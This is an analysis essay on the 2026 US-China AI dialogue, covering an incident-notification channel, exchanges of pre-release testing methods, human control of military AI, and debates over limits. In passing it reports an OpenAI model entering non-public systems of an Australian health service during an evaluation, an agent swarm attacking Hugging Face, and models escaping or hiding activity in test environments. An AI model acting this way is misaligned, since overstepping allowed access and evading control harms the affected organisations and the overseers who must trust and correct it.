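By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The American government also expected the two countries to exchange advice on how to test models before release. They have not announced any plan to test models together. Supporters disagree about whether the talks should stay technical or lead to limits on AI. Some American officials are reluctant to accept any limits while their country is ahead.

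### From Geneva to Washington

The US and Chinese presidents agreed to government talks on AI after meeting in San Francisco in 2023, and the first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It achieved little, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

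In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither country made its commitment depend on the other's.

They trace the revival of the talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, use the model to strengthen their defences. None of the organisations were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

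Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing that May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed there would be a dialogue. But the two sides did not formalise it at the time, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, then told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

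Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and each government published its own account of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
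| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people. On 29 September he signed an order requiring the US government to adopt his term, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (央视新闻, 2026), a programme from the Chinese state broadcaster. He said that "artificial" means fake and the technology is real. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term. However, the Chinese text still uses "AI".

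The difference in names may be harmless, but the two governments would be wise to write down which systems the channel covers. The CFE signatories spent months arguing about whether the Soviet navy's tanks counted.

### What counts as an incident?

Each START notification had a fixed subject, deadline and list of contents, but the AI incident channel has none of these yet, at least in public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert.

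It is unclear whether the channel is working. The Chinese state broadcaster quoted Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, as saying in early October that he understood it was already operating. Five weeks later, Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up and gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

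The rules would have to cover incidents like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, and apologised in late September.

The published texts do not specify whether the United States would have had to tell China if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead. They also do not specify whether any deadline would run from the day the company noticed the intrusion or the day it told the government. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

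An alert would help only if China believed it. Imagine that Chinese officials find the intrusion and think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They expect the United States to send an alert after 90% of accidents, but also after 30% of attacks, as a cover story. Once the alert arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

If the alert came with logs that the Americans would hand over after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the figure would be 90%. Earlier test results could help in a similar way. Chinese officials would find the American explanation easier to believe if they had already seen the same model stray outside its test environment. Shoker and colleagues made a similar argument about flaws that a state discloses in advance.

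The two countries also have a poor record of answering each other's calls. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the notification system was an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. He also noted the lack of private-sector involvement. This is a serious gap, because a company will often be the first to know that its model has misbehaved.

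### Best practices and the Shenzhen summit

The official statement closest to joint assessment was in Bessent's speech on 10 November 2026 to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

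Bessent promised an exchange of methods. American testers might, for instance, explain how they search for hacking ability without saying how well any model did. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing before release, according to EconoTimes.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

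The promise is sensible but vague. In September CNN reported that an American military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that US forces had begun preparing to board it. According to the Chinese state broadcaster, an officer reviewed the intelligence just before the operation and discovered that a chatbot had helped to write it. The officer prevented the mistake, but other people had already acted on the report, so human involvement alone does not guarantee much.

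It is unclear whether the November exchange on AI took place as a separate meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. By 17 November neither government had announced a date. The leaders may have treated their conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

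The record so far looks like this:

| Subject | What the two governments have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI | Both agreed to them in September 2026 | Public information on participants and schedule |
| Incident alerts | Both agreed to a channel | Staffing, threshold, deadline and response |
| Testing methods | Bessent expects an exchange | Public Chinese confirmation |
| Military decisions | Bessent says both leaders want humans involved | A definition of involvement, and any way to check it |
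| Test results | Nothing public | An agreement to share them |
| Joint tests | Nothing public | An agreement to hold them |
| Limits on development | No commitment to slow down | – |

### Talking without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should be a regular exchange between technical experts, without trading concessions. The two governments would explain how they test for and reduce a short list of dangers. The list might begin with AI help for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Each country would then adopt whatever it found useful, for its own reasons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls such an arrangement "parallel".

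They would exclude three disputes from the talks: American export controls on chips, China's practice of publishing its models' weights, and Chinese access to the best American models. They argue that China would see American pressure in the talks to stop publishing weights as an attempt to hold back its industry. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid repeating the problems of the Geneva talks.

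This plan's main advantage is that it requires little of either government. A dialogue that set no limits would also avoid the kind of dispute that drove Russia out of the CFE treaty, but an unrelated dispute could still stop it, as one stopped New START's data exchange.

A more serious drawback is that sharing test methods alone would do little to correct misperception. A Chinese official who learns how Americans test for hacking ability still does not know how an unreleased American model scores. Common methods would at least make later results comparable.

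Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, also favours a cautious start. He told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way. It is hard to find information that is both harmless and new, because CAISI already describes many of its tests in public and anyone can read the international network's guide to good practice. The two countries would learn more from a side-by-side test of an open Chinese model, although sharing the logs would reveal something about how each side's testers work.

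The exclusions in MacCarthy and Schonander's plan limit how far it can extend beyond open models. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom they quote, calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". All three were discussing access for cyber defence, which would give a Chinese organisation far more freedom than a supervised test would. But a joint assessment of closed American models would still need some form of access, and American politicians might not distinguish between the two.

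### Asking for limits

Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, has larger ambitions. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he thinks one goal should be safety agreements, which would probably hold back Chinese AI to some extent and American AI a little. He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and argues that this need not prevent cooperation on safety. Like MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks.

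The best argument for McGuire's approach is that talking does not by itself make close rivals more careful, whereas limits would restrain both directly.

But China has little reason to accept limits from a country openly trying to keep it behind. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told them that China sees America's zero-sum attitude as the main problem in their AI rivalry. MacCarthy and Schonander reply to McGuire that the two sides might eventually discuss limits, but only after building a minimum of trust.

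McGuire's plan would also need an agreed way to measure what models can do, which the dialogue does not yet provide. His plan therefore depends more on joint assessment than MacCarthy and Schonander's does, and the measurements would have to come before the agreements.

Triolo takes a middle position. He suggests that the talks could set up a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biological security and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too much for the next stage.

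### Starting with loss of control

Both governments have reason to worry about AI that escapes human control, whoever built it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, made this case in the Chinese state broadcaster's programme. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that today no country wants AI to take over.

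Recent incidents, such as the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, make the danger easier to take seriously. Bessent has also treated the danger as a subject for the talks. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a September article in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, reported that the dialogue and its emergency line were meant to help the two sides agree on major risks such as runaway agents.

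A shared danger may not be enough to make the United States and China act together. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, and a government that thinks one is unlikely will not sacrifice much to avoid it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

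The subject is also sensitive because an agent that can break out of a sealed computer has skills that would help it break into someone else's. Chinese officials could learn a good deal about an American model's hacking ability from a full report on how it escaped its test environment. The two sides could start with warning signs, such as whether a model tries to hide what it is doing, and leave the technical details of successful escapes for later.

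### Would a deal favour China?

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Even Amodei, who called in September for a slowdown, wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world.

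On this view, arms control is a bad guide because it usually involved rivals who had similar things to trade. China would learn more from a joint test than the United States would, because the United States can already download most leading Chinese models. Limits could also be uneven. Courts and journalists scrutinize American companies, so Washington might find it harder than Beijing to hide a violation.

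These are good reasons to insist on equal terms, but they don't rule out every exchange. The United States could agree to take part only if unreleased Chinese models are included. It could also start by comparing methods, which would reveal far less than a test of an American model.

In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If American officials will talk only while they believe they are well ahead, a joint test that showed a narrow gap could end the cooperation. He also said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the work and then "roll those out to the world", which China is unlikely to see as an exchange.

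### What Chinese officials and experts say

Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported that on 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He also stressed the central role of the United Nations.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, draws on conversations with people close to the negotiations to set out three aims for the November dialogue. The two sides should agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They should decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to do so. They should also give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries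 be heard.

The second aim would fill most of the gaps in the September agreement. It also goes further than the American proposals in one respect, by calling for consequences when a government fails to report. The commentary argues that without reports nobody can build a record of cases or learn how the risks are changing. The reasoning behind a data exchange is similar, since each report makes the exchange more valuable.

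Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the notification system could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He said it "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust" because it is based on shared vulnerabilities. He thinks named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side work out the other's intentions early in a crisis. MacCarthy and Schonander want trust to come before red lines. The two views are compatible because an alert commits a government to much less than a red line does.

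The commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), published in China's official Economic Daily (经济日报), comes closest to endorsing joint assessment. It says that the two countries should share experience and assess risks together to reduce misjudgements. The Chinese phrase, 联合研判, means studying a situation and reaching a judgement jointly, which officials could do in a meeting without testing any model. The commentary is not a government offer, but it does show that an official Chinese newspaper can describe shared assessment as useful to China, and not only as an American demand.

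### Who would test for China?

It is not clear which Chinese organisation would carry out joint tests, even if both leaders wanted them. Neither CnAISDA nor any of its members has a publicly clear mandate to test frontier models for the state, speak for it about the results and require a company such as Moonshot to submit an unreleased model.

The talks grew out of trade negotiations, and the people running them add to the problem. Bessent is a finance minister, and He Lifeng is in charge of economic policy. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. His presence would give the talks political weight, but American engineers could again have no one to discuss test procedures with.

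China could solve this without creating a new institute. It could name one organisation as its evaluator for the dialogue, borrow specialists from Shanghai AI Laboratory or the universities, and give them written authority to compare methods with CAISI. A first trial on a model with public weights would not need any company's permission. For unreleased models, however, the evaluator would need power over Chinese companies, and the United States would need to know that Beijing would keep the evaluator's promises.
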